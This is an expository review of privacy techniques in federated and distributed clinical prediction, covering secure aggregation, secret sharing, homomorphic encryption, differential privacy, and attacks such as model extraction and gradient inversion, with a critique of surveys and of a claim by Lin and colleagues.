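# Privacy in federated and distributed clinical prediction: protecting the patient's query and the doctor's model together

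## What can leak when several parties make one prediction

Clinical prediction means estimating something about a patient that nobody can yet observe, such as whether a lung nodule is malignant or whether the patient will survive the next year. The estimate is based on earlier patients, through a doctor's memory or the fitted numbers in a statistical model. More patients usually make for a better estimate, and no single hospital has enough patients with rare conditions. In federated and distributed prediction, hospitals, doctors and companies produce one prediction from records and models that stay in different places. The privacy problem is what each participant can learn about the others in the process.

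Suppose a patient has a lung nodule. A specialist in another city has fitted a prediction rule on the records of three hospitals. The rule estimates the chance of cancer from age, smoking history, weight and a few blood values. The local doctor submits the patient's values through an online platform and receives a percentage. The values are the query, the local doctor is the querier, and the specialist is the model owner.

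### Records, query, model, answer

This arrangement can leak the hospitals' training records, the query, the model and the answer. Each matters to different people.

The hospitals hold the records and are legally responsible for them, but the earlier patients, who take no part in the new prediction and will never hear of it, have the most to lose. Rahimian, Panny and Joshi (2026) point out in *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* that exposure of health data can lead to discrimination in employment, insurance and services, and European law gives such data special protection for that reason. A model fitted on the records can carry traces of individual patients even if the files never leave the hospital.

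A patient's query is usually protected by leaving out the name, but this protection is weak. *Striking the Perfect Balance* (Lin, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes an "attribute attack", in which someone on a medical platform, possibly one of its own doctors, compares a patient's race, age and weight with a public table that contains names. Blood pressure and blood sugar change from day to day, so an exact match is unlikely, and Lin and colleagues count a patient as identified if the nearest row in the table is within a set distance. Asking several doctors instead of one improves the prediction but also increases the number of people who could attempt this attack.

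The specialist worries instead about being copied. A platform can invent patients, send them to the specialist, and store the replies. With enough pairs of question and reply, it can fit a model that behaves like the specialist's (model extraction). In the account of Lin and colleagues, the platform then drops the doctor and keeps using the doctor's judgement without paying for it. The platform's combined prediction is as accurate as before, so patients would have no reason to notice. How seriously to take this argument depends on who runs the platform, since it concerns what a platform could gain by cheating. Doctors are already uneasy about being replaced. In August 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) places that framework in the debate over whether AI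 will replace them. A company that sells predictions has a more direct reason to prevent copying, because its model is its product.

Somebody has to receive the prediction, but the patient wants it kept from insurers and employers, who would find a forecast about a named person more useful than the blood values behind it. It is less clear whether the specialist should see it. In ordinary practice the specialist does, and can catch an absurd result. Some encrypted systems show the prediction only to the querier, so the specialist who supplies it cannot check it for errors.

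### What leaves the hospital in federated learning

Federated learning lets the three hospitals train one model while each keeps its records on site. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a round of training. A central server sends every hospital the current model, a list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital adjusts the parameters to fit its own records better and returns them. The server averages the returned parameters, weighting each hospital's by its number of records, and sends out the average to start the next round. If hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 records return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one parameter, its new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35.

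This hides the records from the server and the other hospitals. The server can still see each hospital's update, and every participant receives the finished model. Hospitals that want to share a model will not mind every participant having it, but the specialist would.

An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of training phone keyboards to predict the next word. Such a model usually has at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and that parameter changes only if the user has typed the word, so anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. A clinical model with one input per diagnosis code has the same weakness, because the data change the parameters attached to an input only if someone at the hospital has that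 code.

The server, however, needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation reveals nothing else to it. In the scheme of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds all the updates together. The sum can show that one or more participants used a word, or recorded a diagnosis, but not which ones. With about a thousand participants, each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, the scheme increases traffic modestly, to 1.73 times what the unmasked updates would need.

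### Three hospitals add their case counts

Secret sharing achieves something similar by splitting each number into random-looking parts. Say the three hospitals, North, South and East, found 41, 17 and 8 malignant nodules last year and want the total without showing each other their counts. They keep only the last three digits of every sum, so 1,041 becomes 41. North draws two random numbers, 512 and 306, and picks 223 as the third so that all three add up to 41. South and East split their counts the same way. Each hospital keeps one part and sends one to each of the others.

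| Count to share | Part held by North | Part held by South | Part held by East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North: 41 | 512 | 306 | 223 |
| South: 17 | 88 | 740 | 189 |
| East: 8 | 905 | 433 | 670 |
| Subtotal announced | 505 | 479 | 82 |

Each hospital adds up the parts it holds and announces the subtotal. The subtotals sum to 1,066, which is 66 on the dial, the correct total.

Before the subtotals come out, North learns nothing from the number 88 it received from South. Even someone holding both 88 and 740 would know nothing about South's count, because every value of the last part is equally likely. If the last part is 189, the count is 17, and if it is 489, the count is 317. No amount of computing power changes this, whereas encryption is only as strong as the mathematical problem it relies on.

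The holders can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. The later section on chest X-rays explains how multiplication works. Protocols that let parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs are called secure multi-party computation (MPC).

*Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues, 2024) reports a joint analysis of real patient data from two university hospitals, one in Munich and one in Rome. Each hospital had treated 24 people for tumours that had spread to the adrenal gland, too few for much analysis at either place alone. The researchers split the data into secret shares across three servers, one for each hospital and one for a neutral university partner. Uploading the Munich data took 942 milliseconds, and the means, medians and frequency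 tables they timed took less than a second each. The project took 14 months from proposal to first calculation and produced 98 pages of data protection documents, though ordinary data sharing would also have required most of that work.

### A rule applied to encrypted numbers

So far the hospitals have only pooled what they know. To answer the patient's query, however, the specialist has to compute on values they are not allowed to see.

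Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets the model owner compute a prediction from a query it cannot read. The querier encrypts the query and keeps the only key. The model owner's computer works on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which the querier decrypts. In the Paillier scheme, one of the simpler kinds, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to the third power produces an encryption of three times that number. Suppose the specialist's rule gives 3 points for each decade of age and 2 points for each decade of smoking, and the patient is 60 and has smoked for 40 years. The querier sends encryptions of 6 and 4. The specialist's computer cubes the first, squares the second, multiplies the results, and returns an encryption of 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26. The querier decrypts the 26 without seeing the weights, and the specialist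 never sees the patient's numbers or the result.

Baranski (2024), in *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference*, distinguishes input privacy for the client from model privacy for the server, and notes that some applications need only input privacy because the model is public. Secure inference means running a trained model while keeping both the input and the model hidden. Paillier encryption can compute weighted sums and little else. A neural network also has non-linear steps between its sums, and for those the parties need either fully homomorphic encryption, which is much slower, or a combination of homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation.

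When several hospitals encrypt data for a joint computation, whoever holds the decryption key can read everything. Multiparty homomorphic encryption splits the key among the hospitals, and a later section describes a system built on it.

### Training and prediction expose different things

Training uses the hospitals' records to produce a model, and prediction uses that model to answer a query. A tool that protects privacy in one phase may offer no protection in the other, and a paper with "privacy-preserving" in its title often covers only one of them.

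Secure aggregation can hide every hospital's update from the server through hundreds of training rounds, but it does not protect the patient's age, weight and blood values when the local doctor later sends them to the finished model on the specialist's machine. Similarly, the encrypted score described above hides the new patient's data completely from the specialist, but it does not protect the training records, which the specialist could have received by email in an unprotected spreadsheet.

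What can leak also depends on where the model runs. If federated learning has put a copy in the local doctor's hospital, the query never leaves the building and needs no encryption, but the hospital then has the model. Secure hardware, covered in a later section, is meant to keep the hospital from reading the model it hosts.

### Curious, malicious and colluding parties

Every claim that a party "cannot see" something depends on an assumption about how that party behaves. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but studies all the data it handles. A malicious party may also depart from the protocol.

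In the three-hospital sum, an honest-but-curious North can subtract its own 41 cases from the total of 66 and learn that South and East had 25 between them, but the shares reveal nothing more. If a malicious South announces a subtotal of 579 instead of 479, the total comes out as 166 and nobody can tell why. South could also follow every step correctly but enter a false count at the start. Extra cryptographic checks can catch the wrong subtotal, but they can catch a false count only if someone has vouched for the hospital's data beforehand.

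Such checks take time, and according to Baranski most research on private prediction assumes honest-but-curious parties for the sake of efficiency. Bonawitz and colleagues show how the requirements tighten in secure aggregation. When a phone drops out mid-round, its masks no longer cancel. Participants therefore secret-share their masks in advance, so that those who remain can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. A dishonest server could falsely report that a phone has dropped out and collect what it needs to unmask that phone's update. To prevent this, each participant adds a second mask, and honest participants never release shares of both masks for the same phone. Rebuilding a mask then requires shares from more than half of the participants if the server is only curious, two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of some of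 the phones. The higher the threshold, the fewer participants can drop out before the round fails.

Collusion is a harder problem. If North and South share their values, 41 and 17, they can subtract both from the total to get East's 8. Cryptography cannot prevent this when only three hospitals take part and the sum is published.

Systems that give the shares to separate servers are also vulnerable to collusion, in this case between the servers. Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, tested a two-server design for detecting network attacks at oilfields, using ten simulated sites. An attacker could estimate each site's mix of traffic types from plain updates, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between estimate and truth, but not from one server's shares. For a hospital, the equivalent would be its mix of diagnoses. The two shares of an update add up to the update, so servers that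 pool their shares can recover it. Aljumaily and colleagues' system does not defend against such collusion, and they want the servers in separate administrative domains. The Munich and Rome system also depends on its three servers not colluding, which rests on a promise between institutions, backed by a signed cooperation agreement.

### What the result itself gives away

All the tools described so far protect the inputs and the intermediate steps. But somebody reads the result at the end, and that result is meant to depend on the inputs.

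The Munich and Rome study contains a small example. Ballhausen and colleagues report 16 men and 8 women among the Munich patients, and 29 men and 19 women in both hospitals together. Subtraction gives Rome's figures, 13 men and 11 women, although Rome's data stayed secret-shared throughout. This particular fact harms nobody, but the same subtraction works for any pair of released totals, and some of the totals are small. For example, one line of a survival table counts a single patient who was alive after ten months of follow-up and had the best score for general fitness. A specialist law firm advised the project to treat the shared data as legally pseudonymised, not anonymous.

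The encrypted score leaks in the same way. A querier can send the values 1 and 0 and get back 3, then send 0 and 1 and get back 2. These two queries reveal the specialist's rule without breaking the encryption. The encryption also helps the querier avoid detection, since the specialist cannot see that the patients' values are unusual.

Records can also leak through a finished model. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured this in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, using gene activity data from 261 people, 162 of them with lupus. The sites jointly computed a set of patterns of gene activity. An attacker who already had a person's profile then tried to tell whether that person was in the data, assuming that members fit the patterns better than outsiders. When the attacker could see each site's own patterns, the attack had an AUROC of 0.91,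 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Secure aggregation, which left only the merged patterns visible, reduced this to 0.61. That is a large improvement but still above chance, and a better attack than the standard one tested might score higher. Secure aggregation helped small sites most, because the unprotected score rose to 0.98 with 20 people per site. It did not reduce another leak. People's scores on the released patterns predicted their ancestry at 0.81 and their sex at 0.65, because the disease signal itself varied with ancestry.

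Malpetti and colleagues think that many published attacks of this kind assume unrealistic access to models and data, and that ordinary security measures would stop them in practice. The lupus attack does require the target's gene profile, which few outsiders have, but another hospital that has treated the same patient might well have it.

Differential privacy is the tool made for results. It adds calibrated noise so that the published output would have been almost as likely without any one person's record. In the definition that Rahimian and colleagues give, a randomised analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets s and s′ that differ in one person's data and any set R of possible outputs,

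Pr[M(s) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(s′) ∈ R] + δ.

A small ε means that the two probabilities nearly agree, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. In one example, a patient considering a clinical trial has a heart condition that raises the risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points. The risk in the general population is 0.01%. A stroke costs the insurer $30,000, so an insurer who knew of the condition would add $600 to the premium. If the trial publishes its results with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the risk that the insurer can infer from them rises by at most 0.01% × (e − 1), or about 0.017 percentage points, so the premium rises by at most about $5.

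The protection weakens with repeated use. In the worst case the epsilons of separate releases add up, so five such analyses of the same patient's data allow a total epsilon of 5. The same formula then gives about 1.5 percentage points, or about $440. Noise also reduces accuracy, most of all in small datasets. Faes and colleagues could not recover their disease pattern under any meaningful privacy budget with a few hundred people, and put the realistic minimum at about a thousand. They used secure aggregation instead, as did *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for gene expression data. According to *FPLIER*, the two tools address different threats: secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the total or the released model. Neither tool hides a new patient's query from the machine that processes it.

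### Four questions for each system

The cases in the following sections combine these tools in many ways, and "private" means different things in different cases. Asking who ends up seeing the training records, the query, the model, and the answer makes the cases comparable. "Seeing" includes what a party can work out from the messages and results it receives. The reply to each of these four questions should state the assumption it depends on.

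In the example of the lung patient and the encrypted score, the specialist saw the training records unless the hospitals used a protected method to train the rule. Only the querier sees the query, as long as the encryption holds. Only the specialist knows the model until a querier sends enough well-chosen queries to recover it, and two are enough for this rule. Only the querier sees the answer, and the specialist cannot check it.

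## What the surveys cover, and the claim that one side is left exposed

Recent surveys of privacy methods in healthcare deal mostly with training records. They give much less space to the query and to whether the model stays secret once it starts answering queries. A survey can list a dozen encrypted systems without making clear whether any of them has answered an encrypted query.

### Thirty-eight studies of federated learning

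In *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026) collected peer-reviewed work from January 2020 to December 2024 that applied federated learning to healthcare and discussed its ethics, including privacy. Their search returned 3,047 records. They removed 612 duplicates and 2,167 papers with unsuitable titles or abstracts, which left 268 to read in full. The article also gives this number as 302, but only 268 fits the subtraction. They then excluded 230 papers, leaving 38. Of those excluded, 87 had too little methodological detail, 74 had no clinical validation, 44 were too old and 25 were not in English.

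Differential privacy was the most common protection, used in 24 studies. Fifteen used secure aggregation, 12 homomorphic encryption and 8 multi-party computation. Four used a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The counts overlap because 18 studies combined methods. Mir and colleagues write that the combinations outperformed single methods, but the studies differed too much for them to pool the results, so this is more their impression than a measured result. Only five studies had any real-world validation.

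The review is about training. For each study, the reviewers recorded details such as the network layout, communication rounds, privacy technique and accuracy. They did not record whether a new patient's data stayed hidden during prediction, or whether people using the finished model could read the model itself. The review reports that homomorphic encryption slowed training, but it doesn't show how many of the 12 studies that used it, if any, could answer an encrypted query.

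Their summary table also wrongly lists the guarantee of homomorphic encryption as information-theoretic, meaning that no amount of computing power can break it. Secret sharing does have that guarantee.

### Surveys that look past training

In *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026) give prediction more attention than the other surveys do. They started from 25,761 records, read 1,968 papers in full and kept 87. The lead author did the screening and took doubtful cases to the other two, which is a weaker check than two people screening independently.

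Ay and colleagues sort methods by the phase in which people mainly use them. They place federated learning and multi-party computation under training, homomorphic encryption under prediction, and differential privacy under both, though they add that researchers rarely apply differential privacy to the predictions of biomedical models. They conclude that most research concentrates on training and that exposure at prediction time remains underexplored. They noted the phase for every study but give no tally by phase, so the size of the gap is unknown.

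Ay and colleagues' table of threats does include theft of the model, either by an outsider who copies it by sending it queries or by a partner with partial access. They class limits on the number of queries as an established defence against the outsider, and homomorphic encryption as only a partial one. This fits the example in the previous section, where an encrypted score's weights were exposed after two queries.

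Sorting by phase has a drawback, because one system can work in both training and prediction. The table of methods cites the chest X-ray system of Kaissis and colleagues (2021) under training, but it also answers encrypted queries, as a later section describes. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy tools across AI, developers also use multi-party computation in both phases, but they apply homomorphic encryption more often to prediction because prediction needs less computation.

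Other surveys cover a single tool or field. *A systematic review of homomorphic encryption and its contributions in healthcare industry* selected papers by type of encryption scheme or by a focus on healthcare and bioinformatics. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* covers a tool that does not hide the query. *Federated learning frameworks* tabulates biomedical use cases by data type, software, model and privacy method; more than half of these use cases analyse images. In mental health, *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* found that most studies added no formal protection to federated learning and none used secure aggregation.

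Two further surveys count work that covers privacy and security together. *AI Privacy and Security in Healthcare* found 66 studies on privacy, 17 on security and only three on both. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, report that one in 16 surveys of federated learning covers both. Security here includes stopping a participant from corrupting the shared model with false updates. Neither figure shows how often a system protects both the patient and the model owner.

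| Survey | What the reviewers looked for | Studies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mir and colleagues | Federated learning in healthcare with some discussion of ethics, 2020–2024 (3,047 records) | 38 |
| Ay and colleagues | Privacy methods in biomedical AI, 2015–2025 (25,761 records) | 87 |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Attacks, defences and software in federated learning, any field (2,002 papers, cut by an impact score) | 217 |
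| *A systematic review of homomorphic encryption and its contributions in healthcare industry* | Homomorphic encryption, general and medical (1,815 papers) | 69, plus 19 for background |
| *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* | Differential privacy in medical deep learning (4,242 records) | 74 |
| *Federated learning frameworks* | Use cases of federated learning in biomedicine | 22 |
| *AI Privacy and Security in Healthcare* | Privacy or security of AI in healthcare, 2019–2025 | 80 |

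In 2020, Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues were already looking for weak points at every stage of building and using a medical model, in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*. Six years later, the counts still describe training far better than prediction. They can't show whether anyone has protected the query and the model together, so answering that requires examining individual systems.

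### The claim of Lin and colleagues

In July 2025, Lin and colleagues argued that nobody had adequately protected the patient's query and the doctor's model together. They write that on a platform where several doctors answer one patient's query, a system that protects only the patient or only the doctors leaves a critical gap.

Lin and colleagues reject joining a patient-side system to a doctor-side one for two reasons. First, the systems use different algorithms. In their example, the patient-side scheme uses decision trees and the doctor-side scheme uses deep learning. Second, even if the parts fitted together, nobody could say how much accuracy would be lost for a given amount of privacy, and they consider that uncertainty unacceptable in medicine.

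They also reject the standard tools. Older ways of blurring a patient's data, such as replacing exact ages with age bands or averaging small groups of similar patients, require the whole dataset, but patients come to a platform one at a time and expect a reply. Encryption requires expertise that individuals usually lack and too much computation for real-time feedback. In the existing doctor-side systems, the model is either public or tied to a specified algorithm, while doctors want to choose their own method and keep it private.

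Four earlier systems carry most of the argument, and later sections examine them.

| System | How Lin and colleagues describe it | Whom they say it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Mathew and Obradovic (2011) | Hospitals match a query against their own records and send only summary statistics, from which a central agent builds a decision tree | Patients in the introduction, both sides in the literature review |
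| Dayan and colleagues (2021) | Federated learning with differential privacy, to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients will need | Doctors |
| Kaissis and colleagues (2021) | Federated learning with differential privacy and encrypted aggregation of updates | Doctors |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | Federated deep learning with homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation | Doctors |

Lin and colleagues classify Mathew and Obradovic's system inconsistently. They treat it as patient-side when arguing that one-sided protection falls short and that one-sided systems cannot be joined. In the literature review, they write that it addresses privacy concerns on both sides, but object that it was not designed against model extraction and that Mathew and Obradovic did not discuss prediction performance. A few lines later, they describe protection for both patients and doctors as outside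 the scope of existing work.

These statements are consistent only if the claim is narrower than it first appears, and means that no earlier system defends the patient against the attribute attack and the doctor against model extraction while keeping full accuracy. That may well be true, but Lin and colleagues chose the two attacks themselves and designed their own platform, described in a later section, to resist them. An older system could hide the query and the model quite well and still fail to resist these two attacks, which its designers had never heard of.

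The "doctors" column has a different problem, because it mixes up two things that can leak, stored data and the doctor's model. In this description, Dayan and colleagues protect stored data, which mainly concerns the privacy of earlier patients. A federated system can guard those records carefully and still give the finished model to every participant. Lin and colleagues say in one place that the system of Zhang and colleagues prevents the theft of doctors' models, and in another that it safeguards local medical data, but a system might do either without the other. For the cases that follow, it is safer to ask about records and model separately, and to reserve "patient" for the person whose query is being answered.

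### Taking the claim apart

The broad version of the claim is that every system before July 2025 exposed either the query or the model. A single counterexample would refute it, but that system would have to hide both during the same prediction, since a method that hides the model during training and the query later may leave the model readable in between. Ay and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption can protect both the model and the input, but this potential is weaker evidence against the claim than a working clinical system would be.

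The claim that one-sided systems cannot be combined goes well beyond the evidence. One pair of systems with mismatched algorithms shows that those two do not fit together, but it is little evidence about whether the tools inside them can be combined. Hospitals could train a model with secure aggregation and then answer queries on it with homomorphic encryption, provided the encryption can handle the kind of model they trained. The 18 studies in the review by Mir and colleagues show that combining tools is common, though a study that adds differential privacy to secure aggregation may still protect only the training records.

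Ay and colleagues better explain the difficulty of combining privacy tools. The guarantees of two tools may rest on assumptions that do not match, and the field has no standard way to work out what protection remains when developers combine them. For example, noise added to the output of an encrypted computation can be miscalibrated. It is easier to check whether a combination reduces accuracy. Multi-party computation adds no noise, but homomorphic encryption often requires developers to replace a neural network's non-linear steps with simple polynomials, which can make predictions worse. Comparing the encrypted and ordinary versions of a model on the same patients would measure any loss.

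Lin and colleagues cite Hastings and colleagues (2023) on the heavy computation but do not say how many seconds "real-time" allows. The surveys give slowdowns as multipliers. Ay and colleagues report that multi-party computation slows deep learning by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and that fully homomorphic encryption makes prediction 10 to 1,000 times slower. These multipliers mean little without the model's original speed. At 1,000 times slower, a model that normally answers in a millisecond takes one second, but one that normally takes two seconds needs more than half an hour. The later cases have to supply actual times, and the acceptable wait depends on the decision. A doctor planning a follow-up scan for a lung nodule can wait minutes or hours, but one deciding whether a patient needs a ventilator usually can't.

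Whether encryption is too specialised depends on who has to understand it. Rahimian and colleagues largely agree with Lin and colleagues, writing that many organisations cannot meet the computing and IT requirements of cryptographic methods. But they also cite a system built on multiparty homomorphic encryption as evidence that joint analysis across institutions is feasible. Ay and colleagues mention software libraries that let non-specialists write secure computations without handling the cryptography directly, but warn that badly set parameters or outdated libraries can undo the protection. The need for specialist knowledge would be a decisive objection if every patient and doctor had to manage the encryption. If the platform's engineers can build it into the software once, patients need to know no more about it than they know about the encryption in their web browser.

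Lin and colleagues want doctors to be able to choose their own method, which is harder to support with encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a program apply a specialist's fitted rule to encrypted values, but a doctor who relies on judgement has to see the values themselves. On a platform where people make the predictions, patients must therefore either trust the doctors or send them altered data, which may make the prediction worse.

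Model extraction needs a separate test, because a system can hide the query and the model throughout a prediction and still return answers that let someone reconstruct the model. In the attack that Lin and colleagues describe, the platform sends the queries itself, so under homomorphic encryption it would hold the key to the answers. The doctor's protection then depends on how much each answer reveals about the model and how many answers the platform can collect.

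## Federated training across hospitals

A hospital can download the finished COVID-19 oxygen model and run it on its own patients without sending their data anywhere. Anyone else can download it too, so the model is not secret. The published system therefore comes closer to protecting the patient with a query but not the doctors, whereas Lin and colleagues list it among the systems that protect the doctors but not the patient.

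### An oxygen forecast from twenty institutions

Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) describe the model, EXAM, in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*. EXAM uses a chest X-ray and the patient's age, vital signs and blood tests to estimate how much breathing support the patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving in the emergency department. Its score runs from 0 to 1. In the training data, a patient breathing room air counted as 0, one on a ventilator as 0.75, and one who had died as 1.

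Twenty institutions on four continents prepared 16,148 cases, with and without COVID-19. Each site used 70% of its cases for training, 10% to choose between versions of the model and 20% for testing. In each of 200 training rounds, every site trained the model once on all its training cases and sent its changes to the server, which computed a weighted average. The part of the network that processes the X-ray had already been trained on another collection of images. The sites left it unchanged and trained only the layers that combine its output with the other clinical values.

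For the 24-hour forecast, models trained at a single site had an average AUROC of 0.795 on that site's own test patients, compared with 0.920 for EXAM. On patients from all sites, the single-site models averaged 0.667. For the 72-hour forecast, single-site models averaged 0.760 on their own sites' patients, compared with 0.899 for EXAM. At the largest of three hospitals that took no part in training, EXAM correctly identified 95% of the patients who would be on a ventilator or dead within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88% of the others.

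The averages count every site equally, although the supplement by Dayan and colleagues lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. At the largest site the AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.938, and at the smallest from 0.542 to 0.875, but the smallest site's test set had only about five patients. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) found a clearer pattern among 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The average AUROC rose by 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. So small hospitals have the most to gain from joining, but their patients are also the easiest to expose, as the attacks below show.

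The EXAM sites sent their updates over an encrypted connection, which stops outsiders from reading them in transit but does not stop the server. Dayan and colleagues also tried sending only the largest changes in each update, and found that a site could hold back three quarters of the changes with little loss of accuracy. They call this a differential privacy technique, which may be why Lin and colleagues describe the system as using differential privacy. But the scheme adds no noise, so it does not provide the guarantee that defines differential privacy. Dayan and colleagues mention adding noise as a possible extension. It is also unclear how much the scheme hides, since the changes it still sends are the largest and probably the most informative.

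When training ended, the server sent every site the finished model and the best local version from each of the other sites for testing. The local versions are more worrying for privacy because each is the shared model after further training on one site's patients, and secure aggregation is designed to hide this kind of information. The smallest site had about 17 training cases. By the end of October 2020, EXAM was public in an online catalogue run by NVIDIA, the chip company that organised the study.

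Keeping the records apart meant that at most sites the researchers could not examine the patients behind EXAM's mistakes. They could study the causes of failure properly only at one independent hospital.

### Working back from an update to a patient

In the simplest form of federated learning, a hospital runs a batch of patient records through the model and returns a gradient, a list showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter. An attacker can use gradient inversion to try to reconstruct the records from that list.

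Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) set out the usual procedure in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. The attacker, typically whoever runs the server, has the current model and the gradient that a hospital sent. The attacker invents a patient, often starting from random noise, and computes the gradient this invented patient would have produced. The attacker then adjusts the invented patient to bring the two gradients closer together, and repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker looks for the x and y that minimise

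d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x\*, y\*)),

where x\* and y\* are the real patient's data and outcome, L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient, and d is a measure of distance. If only one record could have produced the gradient, a perfect match is that record. If many different images produce almost the same gradient, the search may end at any of them.

For some models, an attacker can compute a patient's data from the gradient without a search. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, attack networks whose first layer is fully connected, so every unit in it receives all of a patient's values. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A patient for whom a unit outputs zero contributes nothing to that unit's part of the gradient. If only one patient in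 the batch activates the unit, the gradient for each weight is that patient's corresponding value times some factor, and the gradient for the constant is the factor alone. Dividing the first by the second gives the patient's exact value.

Suppose a batch contains a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 150 and a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120. Only the older patient activates unit A, but both activate unit B.

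| What the attacker reads | Constant | Age weight | Blood pressure weight | After dividing by the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.02 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 60 and 150 |
| Unit B | 0.05 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 48 and 132 |
| Unit B, minus the older patient | 0.03 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 40 and 120 |

Unit B gives a blend of the two patients' records that matches neither. But the attacker already has the older patient's record from unit A and can use the model to work out how much that patient contributed to unit B. Subtracting that contribution leaves only the younger patient's data. In a large batch, the attacker can use each recovered record to expose others in the same way.

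Membership inference, which Faes and colleagues tried on the lupus data, aims only to learn whether a person whose record the attacker already holds was in the training data. Yesmin (2025) describes a common version in *MedHE*, which relies on models usually being more confident about cases they were trained on. The attacker runs the record through the model and compares its confidence with its confidence about similar people who were certainly not in the training data. A clearly higher value suggests that the person was. For EXAM, a correct guess would reveal that someone had been to an emergency department and taken a COVID-19 test, which is fairly harmless, unlike a correct guess about a model trained at an HIV clinic. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone does not prevent this attack, because the attacker can work from the finished model.

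### Whether the attacks work outside the laboratory

Researchers have tried gradient inversion on several kinds of medical data. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) simulated hospitals with different amounts of data, batch sizes and privacy settings, and recovered images even when a hospital had processed several batches before sending its update. Valadi and colleagues object that such reconstructions of medical images rely heavily on knowing in advance what the images look like. The objection is fair, because most chest X-rays look alike and an attacker can produce a convincing one without learning much about the patient. A later section describes a reconstruction test on chest X-rays by Kaissis and colleagues.

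Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, worked with several types of medical image. They argue that spreading noise evenly either loses too much accuracy or protects too little, and they direct their defence at the sensitive parts of each image. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) measured worst-case leakage from radiology reports, with no defence and an attacker under no practical constraints. It warns that nobody has yet shown that the usual defences work on this kind of text.

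The evidence that attacks weaken under realistic conditions comes mostly from ordinary photographs. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) found that some of the strongest attacks assumed the attacker knew the correct labels and certain averages from inside the network. Without this information, the attacks became much weaker, although the paper still reports that batches smaller than 32 are unsafe. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), attacks that work by searching do worse with larger batches, more complicated networks and better-trained models, and doubling the image resolution hinders them more than doubling the batch size. *CENSOR* (2025) reports that most attacks succeed only early in training.

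Valadi and colleagues make the strongest claim, that reconstruction by searching is improbable even from a single image when the hospitals use modern image networks and the server follows the protocol. Their result does not cover a server that tampers with the model or an attacker who has trained a separate image generator on similar patients. They also leave open whether it applies to tables of clinical values.

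Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered every record in a batch of 64 rows of tabular data, and 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128, by only reading the gradients of an honestly trained network. A server that altered the model could recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred. These results do not contradict those of Valadi and colleagues, who studied a different attack on different networks. Image networks usually begin with layers that process small patches, while a network for blood values often begins with the fully connected layer that the division trick needs. The common advice to use batches of at least 32 therefore offers little assurance for many clinical models.

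The exact attack works only if the hospital sends the gradient of a single batch. The EXAM sites went through all their training cases before sending anything, which at a large site means many batches. At the site with about 17 training cases, a full pass might have been only one batch, although the sites' training method also rescaled the gradients, which would complicate the division. The risk can therefore differ between hospitals in the same project. Attackers may also combine evidence from many rounds, an approach that *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists among recent developments.

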